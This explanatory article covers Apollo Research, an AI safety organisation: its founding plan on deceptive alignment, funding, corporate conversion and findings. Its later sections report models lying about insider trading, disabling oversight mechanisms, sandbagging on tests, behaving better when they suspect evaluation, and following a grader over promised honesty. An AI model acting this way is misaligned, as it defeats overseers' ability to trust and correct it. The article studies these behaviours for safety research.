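# The Founding of Apollo Research and What Became of Its Plan

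## What did Apollo Research propose in May 2023, and why deception?

A group of researchers launched Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in London in May 2023. It focuses mainly on deception by AI models, particularly the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The founders planned to test models for such deception, study how they work internally, audit the leading AI companies from outside and advise governments.

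Marius Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *Announcing Apollo Research*, posted on 30 May on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers debate the risks of AI. The other signatories were Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. Hobbhahn (2023) posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum that day. Apollo Research (2023) published a shorter version on its website, dated 29 May, that is milder in places.

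### Deceptive alignment

Developers train a model by scoring its output and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score. The scores depend on what the model does, so they cannot show why it does it. A model may score well because it has the aim its developers intended, or because it has a different aim and behaving well during training is the best way to keep that aim intact. If a model of the second kind also hides its real aim from the people who oversee it, it is deceptively aligned. Hobbhahn later explained the idea to Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by imagining two people with different goals. One can pretend to share the other's goal, collect what the other offers, and then pursue their own goal.

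Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and linked the extreme case to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a "treacherous turn". They gave the example of a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If the robot goes to B during training, they modify it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. In this set-up, the robot reaches B more often by pretending whenever more than one run remains after training ends.

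Hubinger and colleagues listed three necessary conditions. The system must have an objective that outlasts changes to its parameters, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid modification. It must have some model of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point, because otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

Apollo published its own definition of deceptive alignment in September 2023, in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*. Under this definition, a model is deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief for the sake of some outcome. One of the examples is students who feign interest in a course until they have passed the exam. The definition is wider than the 2019 one. It covers every way developers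 shape and oversee a model, including monitoring after release, and allows for models whose preferences shift with context. But if a language model deceives under one prompt and stops when the prompt asks for honesty, Apollo would count that as an instance of deception and would not call the model deceptively aligned.

### Why the founders started there

The founders began from the claim that deception is a crucial part of many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. They wrote little about why in the launch post, but the September article gives part of the explanation: developers can retrain or restrict a model if they can see that it is misaligned, but a model that hides its misalignment may end up with real power.

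They then argued that many remedies depend on detecting deception. With a way to detect it, alignment researchers could test whether a training method had made a model honest or only better at seeming honest. Lawmakers and the public could see concrete failures. Companies would have evidence on whether a model was deceptive before releasing it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to fool all behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by what it does or says in a set task. They concluded that to detect deception, evaluators would need some white-box access, meaning permission to inspect a model's internals, such as its weights and activations, as well as its outputs. OpenAI researchers have since encountered a mild form of this problem. During one model's training, including on Apollo's own evaluations, they found it hard to tell from the model's written reasoning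 whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

Access to a model's internals only helps someone who can understand them, and the founders judged that interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, could not yet handle the most advanced models. So they planned two lines of work. One would run behavioural evaluations on current models. The other would do basic interpretability research, on a new unsupervised method and on an existing approach to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons. It would also benchmark interpretability tools, for instance by checking whether a tool could find a hidden backdoor in a network. The founders planned to eventually combine both lines of work into a single suite of evaluations.

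The founders' reasoning implied that behavioural testing alone would work only until models became good enough to fool it, and that interpretability had to mature before then. They did not estimate when either would happen.

### Testing the components

Apollo's founders proposed to break deception into narrower capabilities and test each of those first: whether a model has goals, whether it can reason about means to an end (instrumental reasoning), and whether it knows what it is and what situation it is in (situational awareness). They compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but cannot build one. They left open testing for deception directly, in a controlled environment, if that seemed best after weighing the risks. In a hiring post later in 2023, Apollo Research described the aim as tracking how the capabilities needed for deception grow as models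 improve.

These components resemble the three conditions from 2019, and the same logic applies. If deception requires every component, a model that lacks one cannot deceive in this way, and an evaluator can establish that without producing a deceptive model. Finding all of them is less conclusive, because the model might still be honest. Situational awareness and instrumental reasoning also make a model useful for long, ordinary tasks, so as models improve, positive results become common and are weaker evidence of deception.

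Uranium is also easier to measure than a model's capabilities, because an inspector can weigh it without its owner's help, while a capability shows only when the model uses it. Apollo Research acknowledged in September that a model may be deceptive about its capabilities as well as its aims. For example, it might deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests so that its designers will release it. A model with no situational awareness cannot know that it should fail a test of situational awareness, so a negative result is fairly trustworthy for weak models and becomes doubtful around the point at which the capability appears. That is a reason to track the components from one generation of models to the next. Apollo similarly recommended examining a single model's training data and earlier checkpoints, because a final model that recognises oversight might consistently hide its misalignment.

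In the comments on LessWrong, Lukas Finnveden asked what exactly Apollo wanted to measure. An evaluator could try to draw competent deception out of a model by any means, including fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Or the evaluator could ask whether a model is inclined to deceive when its training did not require it. Finnveden added that a test of inclination might need some test of capability as well, to distinguish a model that does not tend to deceive from one that cannot. Hobbhahn answered that Apollo would do all of this, in order:

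1. Test for components of deceptive capability, with a lot of help from the researchers through prompts and fine-tuning.
2. Test for more general deceptive capability, with the same help.
3. Withdraw the help bit by bit and see whether the model still deceives.
4. Work out which training data and methods make models more or less deceptive.
5. Use the results to make it less likely that companies release deceptive models.

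Withdrawing the help shifts the tests from measuring capability towards measuring inclination. A model that deceives only after being fine-tuned on deception has shown that it can deceive, while deception without such help is some evidence that the model tends to deceive.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence there is of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits too freely and relied on anecdote, and that researchers studying scheming risk doing the same. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave in experiments because they supply what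 researchers seem to expect. Even when told they were serving real users, models classified the interaction as a test 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and prompt style. Baek and colleagues reasoned that a schemer that suspects a test should behave well, yet models in such experiments still misbehave. They conceded that a sophisticated schemer might not trust its suspicion.

Baek and colleagues also examined the internals of an open model and could not separate sycophancy from scheming with current methods. This counts against the hope that white-box access would settle questions of motive. Apollo's own definition does not separate the two cleanly either. It excludes sycophancy that a model merely picked up from its training data, but it includes a model whose ultimate aim is to seem aligned, even if it has no further plans.

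### From tests to influence

The founders described four ways the work could reduce risk. Academics and other labs could use Apollo's research, even if no company ever gave Apollo access to a model. With access, Apollo could audit models and help companies avoid building or releasing deceptive ones. Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities could shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their models are safe, as in medicine and aviation. Apollo could also give governments technical advice, for instance on guidelines for evaluations. In the website version, Apollo made a more modest claim about demonstrations, hoping to give people a more accurate picture of what current models can do.

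Along with the auditing, Apollo promised that if it built its tools, used them on potentially dangerous models and found the tools insufficient, it would make the inadequacy of current evaluations widely known and argue against developing and deploying such models. The website version lacks this promise. An auditor that depends on AI companies for access, or perhaps one day for income, harms itself by announcing that audits do not work. The founders set no standard for "insufficient", so Apollo would make that judgment itself. A commenter called Orpheus16 asked what should happen after an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. Sharkey agreed that people had neglected this question and pointed to forthcoming work by others.

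Hobbhahn and colleagues' strongest argument for auditing was that it can turn a "one-shot" alignment problem into a "many-shot" one. Discovering that a model is deceptive after it has real power would be too late, but if evaluators catch the deception earlier, the developers can change the training and try again. Hobbhahn and colleagues did not claim that their approach alone could yield safe AI.

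How much this helps depends on how often the test misses deceptive models. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training attempts produce a deceptive model and that developers retrain until a model passes. Suppose also that the test misses one deceptive model in ten and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 attempts, 50 yield honest models that pass and 5 yield deceptive models that pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are deceptive, compared with 50% without the test. But if developers adjust the training in response to the test, they may select for deception that the test cannot detect, which would shrink the gain.

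The closest comparison in 2023 was ARC Evals, an evaluation team that later became the independent organisation METR. ARC Evals tested for a wide range of capabilities, including self-replication, acquiring resources and seeking power, and relied mostly on behavioural tests. Apollo would concentrate on deception and its prerequisites, and would use fine-tuning and interpretability from the start. The founders called their approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". They thought a second team would be useful even if it had the same agenda, because two somewhat independent teams are less likely to make the same mistakes. Hubinger commented on Apollo's mid-2023 funding application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that an ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would look much like Apollo's. He was a sympathetic judge, since he had mentored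 Hobbhahn and was helping to fund the project.

### Objections

The founders themselves raised the objection that an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities could accidentally create a dangerous deceptive model or publish a blueprint for one, and they called this concern plausible. They answered that the models of 2023 could not cause the serious harms they had in mind, so the information was worth the risk for the time being, and said they would reassess regularly. They also pointed to component tests, since nobody has to build a deceptive model to test for situational awareness. Jordan Taylor, a commenter, accepted the trade-off but urged Apollo to commit in advance to conditions under which it would change course. Taylor also doubted that an evaluation could be convincing when it triggers and still leave enough time to react. The founders named no conditions for changing course, and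 their defence gets weaker every year because it depends on the limits of current models.

M. Y. Zuo asked why the team believed that detecting deception was the "most important and tractable" step, and nobody from Apollo replied in the thread. In its funding application, Apollo Research argued that deceptive alignment had the highest potential for catastrophe, that it could defeat every behavioural test, and that few researchers had studied it empirically. These reasons suggest that the problem was important and neglected, but they do little to show that it was tractable. If a deceptive model can defeat every behavioural test, detection looks harder. The founders' best evidence of tractability was that they had experiments ready and lacked people to run them, which shows that the work could start.

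Deceptive alignment may also be unlikely to arise at all. David Wheaton argued this in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI powerful enough to remake society. His argument depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human text, and so come to understand instructions and ordinary ethics before they have long-term goals. When developers then fine-tune a model to follow instructions, the easiest improvement is to aim it at what it already understands, and a separate, hidden goal adds nothing. Training also changes a model in tiny steps, and a slightly longer-term goal reduces current performance somewhat without making deception worthwhile.

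A reader objected that evolution also works through local effects and still produced people who care about the far future. Wheaton replied that the effects of genes continue indefinitely, so evolution does reward long-term consequences. Wheaton considered models that pursue high scores for their own sake the more plausible danger, but set them aside.

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) gave a subjective probability of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained by standard methods, would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. If good performance helps a model gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give it reason to perform well, while the honest goals that produce the same performance are much more specific. Carlsmith also saw reasons for comfort, since training might keep changing a schemer's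 goals despite the pretence, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires might hurt performance.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized the argument that scheming is likely because many possible goals would lead to it. Carlsmith had already warned that this kind of counting goes wrong if it ignores how strongly training favors some goals over others. Hubinger (2022) took a more extreme position in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, arguing that deceptive alignment is the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI.

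Carlsmith's 25% is not quite comparable with Wheaton's estimate of under 1%, because Carlsmith assumes that the goal-directed, aware model already exists. The two still disagree, since that assumption would explain the whole gap only if the chance of training such a model were under 4%. Much of the disagreement depends on whether small changes, each of which improves the score, can turn an honest model into a schemer, which Carlsmith treats as an open question. A test for deception is urgent if the risk is 25%, but if it is under 1%, the test may still be worth having while "most important" becomes hard to defend, and Wheaton recommended moving effort to governance and other risks. Apollo's component tests could help whichever estimate is right, since they might show whether long-term goals appear before or after a model understands what its developers want, and Wheaton's estimate depends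 on that order.

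## How was it staffed and paid for, and why did it become a company?

### The founding team

Hobbhahn and colleagues listed eight people at launch. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, was finishing a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen and had worked part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, according to Hobbhahn's website. Prospect magazine reported that autumn, in *Can we make AI safe*, that Hobbhahn was 27 and that Apollo worked from a shared office in Whitechapel, east London. Lee Sharkey, who led research and strategy, had worked on the problem of superposition as a research engineer at Conjecture, another AI safety company. Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, had more than 15 years' experience of growing young organisations.

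Dan Braun was lead engineer, and Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists. Hobbhahn and Balesni had both gone through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Beren Millidge signed the launch post but left almost immediately, and the founders amended the list to say that they had parted on good terms.

At least three of the eight are still at Apollo. Its current staff page, *About Apollo*, lists Hobbhahn and Akin in their original posts and Scheurer as a member of technical staff. Bushnaq and Braun are not among the first eight people shown on that page, but they may still work there. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* records that Sharkey became chief strategy officer and later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Balesni co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) with Tomek Korbak and others while still at Apollo,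 and later joined OpenAI. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher in October 2026. OpenAI called the reason a breach of trust, while the researchers called it a dispute about safety.

In August 2023 Balesni and Scheurer led evaluations, while Bushnaq and Braun led interpretability with Sharkey's guidance. At least one person from each group has since left.

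### Hiring

At launch, the founders wrote that their starting team was unusually large, that it would be wise to consolidate for a few months, and that funding was the main thing stopping them from hiring. They estimated a first-year funding gap of $1.4 million and thought they could use $4–6 million beyond what they already had. Five days later, they changed their hiring plans and raised the $4–6 million estimate to $7–10 million.

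The consolidation lasted about two months. In early August Apollo Research opened a hiring round, aiming to make two to four offers for the evaluations team and one to three for interpretability, depending on funding and fit. It had already hired Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir full-time to work on policy.

While the round was still open, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field was wasting talent. Apollo's applicants alone could probably have started a handful of new organisations. Hobbhahn guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. Hobbhahn admitted to having no solid method for these estimates and to being biased, having just founded an organisation.

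Some of the people Hobbhahn had in mind replied to the post. One had led a team in industry, spent a year and a half on independent alignment research, and been rejected repeatedly. This person later added that the post had led to a good job. Another reader asked why the advertised salaries were so high if the supply of talent was so large.

Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at the foundation Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, described a different shortage. She wanted to spend more but lacked the staff to assess proposals. She added that funding new organisations, especially those with young founders, brings complications that grants to individuals do not, so they have to meet a higher standard. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, expected to favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations even if donations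 doubled. One sceptic thought that separate organisations would create more conflict and more ways to leak dangerous information, and preferred new teams inside existing ones.

Apollo's experience partly answers the question about salaries. In its one-year update, Apollo Research (2024) reported that some of the people it wanted had gone to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or pay what they expected. Even when plenty of people can do useful work, an organisation may be desperate to hire very few of them, and Apollo was competing with other employers for those few.

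### The argument over growth

Apollo's plans got their closest public scrutiny on Manifund, a funding site that gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. In mid-2023 Apollo Research used the site to ask for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers or engineers. It estimated that each would cost $150,000–250,000 a year, including salary, visas and computing. Hubinger decided to give $100,000, and Tristan Hume, another regrantor, decided to give $200,000. Hume thought that outsiders could do this research well without huge amounts of computing power, and that an employer in London could hire people who would struggle to get an American visa.

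Hubinger's first reservation was that Apollo might grow too quickly and overextend itself. Anton Makiievskyi, another commenter, shared the worry but had no idea how to judge it. Apollo answered that for an organisation in its position, growing too slowly was the bigger risk:

- It had a clear agenda, and the number of experiments it could run was the only limit on progress.
- Many of the team had worked together before and got on well.
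- Several of them had supervised people.
- Good candidates in the field were easy to bring in.
- Time was short, and other evaluation companies would appear that did not care about catastrophic risk.
- It could always skip a hiring round if it had grown too fast, whereas a typical round took three months from advertisement to first day.

In hindsight, more than the number of experiments seems to have held Apollo back. In the one-year update, Apollo admitted that it had tried to build a whole new interpretability framework in about nine months and had moved to large models before it was sure of its results on toy ones. It had also tried to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive, and had to cut that project drastically. More staff would not have fixed either problem. Apollo also had too little outside criticism. It kept its interpretability work private for six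 months, and it had no official advisers for at least its first nine months, which it called a mistake. By April 2024 it had appointed Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo as advisers.

The claims about management held up better. Apollo reported that new employees were usually contributing to its main projects within a week or two, and that spending in the last two full quarters was within 2% of budget. These are Apollo's own figures, but they do not suggest that it had lost control of its growth.

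Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who was otherwise enthusiastic, thought Apollo expensive per person compared with other projects on the site. Apollo replied that independent researchers rarely include office space, insurance, pensions or computing in their grant applications. Its own budget of about $200,000 per person covered everything, while many technical jobs at safety organisations around San Francisco had starting salaries above that. It said a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000–420,000 before equity. Apollo paid between a tenth and a half of what the large labs did, and hoped to narrow the gap.

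Hubinger also worried that a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models, and that Apollo might draw in people who could have done safety work at the large companies, where access was easier. Apollo did not answer this in the thread, but by its first anniversary it had tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before the service was released. Hobbhahn argued in the September post that staff at a new organisation are free to leave, and that the large labs have more money, status and computing power to attract them. The known moves fit that argument better than Hubinger's worry about recruitment, since Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI and some of the candidates Apollo wanted chose industry.

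Austin Chen of Manifund played devil's advocate and suggested that an organisation this popular would find money elsewhere. Apollo said this belief was part of its problem, because several funders had given less, or nothing, on the assumption that somebody else had filled the gap.

### Money and headcount

The largest early grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on existential risk, and less than $200,000 from smaller donors. The total of roughly $2.2 million would have paid eleven people for a year at $200,000 each. Apollo thought it could usefully spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. As a comparison, it cited Redwood Research, another safety lab, which had started with $10 million and received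 another $10 million a year later. Apollo later confirmed that it had used money from Manifund but did not say how much.

Apollo forecast on Manifund that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it had the funds. It grew from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months, reaching the bottom of that range. Because the forecast depended on funding, the result reflects Apollo's fundraising as much as its ability to absorb new people.

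By then Apollo had drawn on seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support. But raising money took far more of the leaders' time than they had expected, leaving less for research and management. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published that December, describes this as the one earlier problem the leaders had been unable to solve. They had kept an average of nine months' funding in reserve and hired five more full-time staff, all of them first choices. They were still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and they wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

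At the end of 2025, Apollo Research was recruiting for every team. The openings included its first full-time lawyer or compliance manager and its first post in Washington. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company had three people in its new San Francisco office and aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June.

### Becoming a company

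Apollo began without a legal form. Rethink Priorities, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, holding the new project's funds and providing its legal status. The founders planned to leave this arrangement after six to 12 months and had not decided what kind of organisation to become. They wrote that, ideally, philanthropic or public money would pay for everything. They thought they might be able to sell auditing services or interpretability tools without harming the mission, but that trying to maximise profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives". Whether they sold anything would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they had a product that both made money and increased safety.

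Apollo was leaning towards becoming a company within months. In the Manifund application, it said it planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter lets its directors weigh a stated public mission against profit. Abramovitch said there that he would rather Apollo stayed a non-profit than sold audits. In September 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he had only recently begun to consider venture capital. Venture capitalists far outnumber donors to AI safety, but taking their money commits an organisation to making a product eventually. A founder who is not honest with them about the goal will end up in conflict with them.

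The change took much longer than a year. In late 2024 a new Apollo Research AI Foundation gained non-profit status in the United States, and Apollo expected to leave its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, early in 2025. Apollo did not announce until 20 January 2026 that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026).

In the announcement, Apollo said the main reason was growing demand for its research and evaluations from AI companies and others, which it did not think a non-profit could meet. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Apollo did not mention its difficulty raising donations, which it had described in both earlier updates and which was one of the two conditions the founders had set in 2023. Philanthropy will still pay for part of the governance work and some of the research.

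Watcher is the product that met the other condition. It is meant to help companies whose engineers use AI agents to write code catch agents that, for example, leak a password or go beyond their task. Security staff set the limits, and Watcher can block an agent as it works and keep a record for them to study afterwards. Apollo says on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher processes trillions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) every month for fast-growing AI firms and multinationals, but it doesn't name any customers there.

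50Y, a venture capital firm, led the first investment round. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it took, but it did not publish the amount.

Apollo made two arrangements to protect the mission and the charity's money. It reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and whose mandate is to put the mission first. The board currently has three seats, so one director in three has that mandate, and the share would be the same on a board of six. A mission director can object but can be outvoted, and the announcement mentions no veto. The first mission director is Kokotajlo, who had been advising Apollo since at least April 2024, so he knows the work well but is not a complete outsider.

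The other arrangement was for the company to buy the non-profit's intellectual property. Donors had paid for the research the new company would build on, so a free transfer would have given investors property funded by charity. Apollo had an outside firm value the property, and the company paid that price, which Apollo has not disclosed. The non-profit is to spend its remaining money on its original purposes, such as building up the field of evaluations, but Apollo had not settled the details.

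### Selling to the companies it tests

An evaluator that AI companies pay has a reason to keep them happy. Even without falsifying results, it may choose gentler tests, word a finding more softly or accept less access than it needs in the hope of another contract. Becoming a company adds investors who expect growth. Selling Watcher gives Apollo another reason to stay on good terms with developers, since a developer whose model it tests may also be a Watcher customer.

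*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay that names Apollo among the leading evaluators, goes further and argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. One reader replied that this was overstated, but that even an honest evaluator does harm if its work leaves people less worried about AI than they should be. That objection would apply to a charity too, and conflict-of-interest rules cannot address it.

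Apollo set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* in November 2025, two months before the conversion. It generally asks to be paid the market rate for its evaluations, because it believes that evaluators deserve fair pay and that no better system exists yet. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any work that would misrepresent its findings. Apart from evaluation fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation must stay out of that evaluation. None of the investors it named in January is a leading AI developer, which is consistent with these rules.

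The rules guard well against a company trying to buy a particular result. They guard less well against Apollo's wish for repeat business, which exists even when every fee is fixed in advance. The published version, which covers only part of the internal policy, also doesn't cover selling products to a company under evaluation. Apollo wrote that it wants evaluation to learn from older, established industries. Financial auditing is an awkward example because American law has, since 2002, barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Apollo's main safeguard here is to keep its product team separate from its research.

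Hobbhahn defended the product business in *The case for AGI safety products*. The argument covers only products that are profitable and also make advanced AI meaningfully safer, so that improving them for customers improves safety too. Hobbhahn conceded that if profit and safety are not closely enough aligned, such products are "an actively bad idea", because the new incentives draw an organisation away from its goals. One reader of the post objected that incentives change as a company grows, and that many successful start-ups end up selling something other than what they first planned.

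Watcher could also make Apollo more independent. If most of the revenue comes from ordinary businesses that use coding agents, Apollo can better afford to lose a contract with an AI developer. But in January 2026 it said that it would first focus on companies at the forefront of building or using agents, and it has not published how much of its income comes from them. Apollo also tests OpenAI's models, and its home page quotes praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. This shows that Apollo's business benefits from the good opinion of a company it evaluates, though it is not evidence that Apollo has softened a finding.

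## What did its research find, and were the two arms ever combined?

### Whether models can scheme

Apollo published its first experiment in November 2023. The researchers put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. A fictional manager emailed it that the company was doing badly, and a fictional colleague passed on an inside tip about a profitable trade. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that GPT-4 consistently traded illegally and lied about it, even when asked directly. Summerfield and colleagues quote written reasoning in which the model decides that it can't admit to using the tip and will write a report that avoids suspicion. The experimenters called this an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often models would behave this way in practice.

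In 2024 Apollo turned to its plan of testing the components of deception separately. It gave GPT-4o 14 tasks on scheming, self-awareness and reasoning about other minds. According to *A Science of Scheming*, a page that collects Apollo's findings, GPT-4o could answer questions about what other people believed but was weak at using such reasoning when acting as an agent. Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Five weeks later, Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities for simple scheming. Apollo later published its finding that the component tests had limited power to predict how models did on its tests of scheming itself, which made them a poor early warning.

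Those tests measured "in-context" scheming, in which a model learns both its goal and that its developers want something else from the material it is given during the test. In the December 2024 study *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then found information showing that its developers had a conflicting goal, and it had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. In another test, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Some models then did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Five of the six models schemed in at least one of the tests: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

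These models are now old, but the result changed Apollo's plans. A month earlier, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had described how a developer could build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. They proposed three core arguments:

- **Scheming inability:** the model lacks the situational awareness or reasoning that scheming requires.
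- **Harm inability:** the model could not cause unacceptable harm by scheming, even if nobody tried to stop it.
- **Harm control:** the model could cause such harm, but safeguards that people have tried hard to break would prevent it.

They related the arguments to each other by splitting the risk into factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

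The inability argument makes the first factor small, and the two harm arguments make the last one small. To make the middle factor small, a developer would have to show that the model is aligned. Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for that to be a core argument.

After the December study, Apollo Research concluded that the general argument that models are unable to scheme no longer applied, and recommended that developers monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models. Apollo had pushed the models hard, but that hardly affects this conclusion, because a single instance of scheming is enough to disprove the claim that a model cannot scheme. It matters much more for the middle factor, because a model that schemes when told to pursue a goal at all costs may never do so in ordinary use.

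### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could reduce scheming. As a stand-in for scheming, they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles against covert action before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently of the training tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

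The same training had a smaller effect on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand the gap. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning partway through a task, removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of tests. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, and that part would not carry over to real use.

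### Why a model behaves well

Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI next looked for where this awareness came from. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which OpenAI also published, they examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This part came before any safety training and had no alignment tests among its training tasks. But over the course of it, the model went from writing that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to writing so in 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

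They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, including in environments where the model did not reason at greater length. In one environment, awareness of the evaluation increased when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. The model seems to have thought about the test mainly when it had a reason to do badly on it.

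Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and the released o3, metagaming on the high-score test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another environment, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. However, metagaming may have fallen only because the model stopped writing such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

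The July 2026 study of reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), depends much less on what a model writes about its motives. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. It behaves exactly like an aligned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made models believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want. They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, because a capable model might have recognised a test if the conflict had been described in the prompt.

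The researchers made two copies of each model. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies faced the same choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The difference in their choices measures how far the model follows the grader. Early attempts that changed only one party's preference had failed because models treated the other parties as sharing it. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the correct party in each case.

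Late in o3's reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so the second copy's honesty seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

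None of these versions of o3 had gone through safety training, so the figures do not describe the released model. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their definition does not distinguish between a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, and only the second would be deceptive alignment.

These studies are part of a shift that Apollo Research described in its May 2026 update. It said that its main agenda had moved from scheming evaluations to a "Science of Scheming", whose two central questions are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Evaluations became the second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do.

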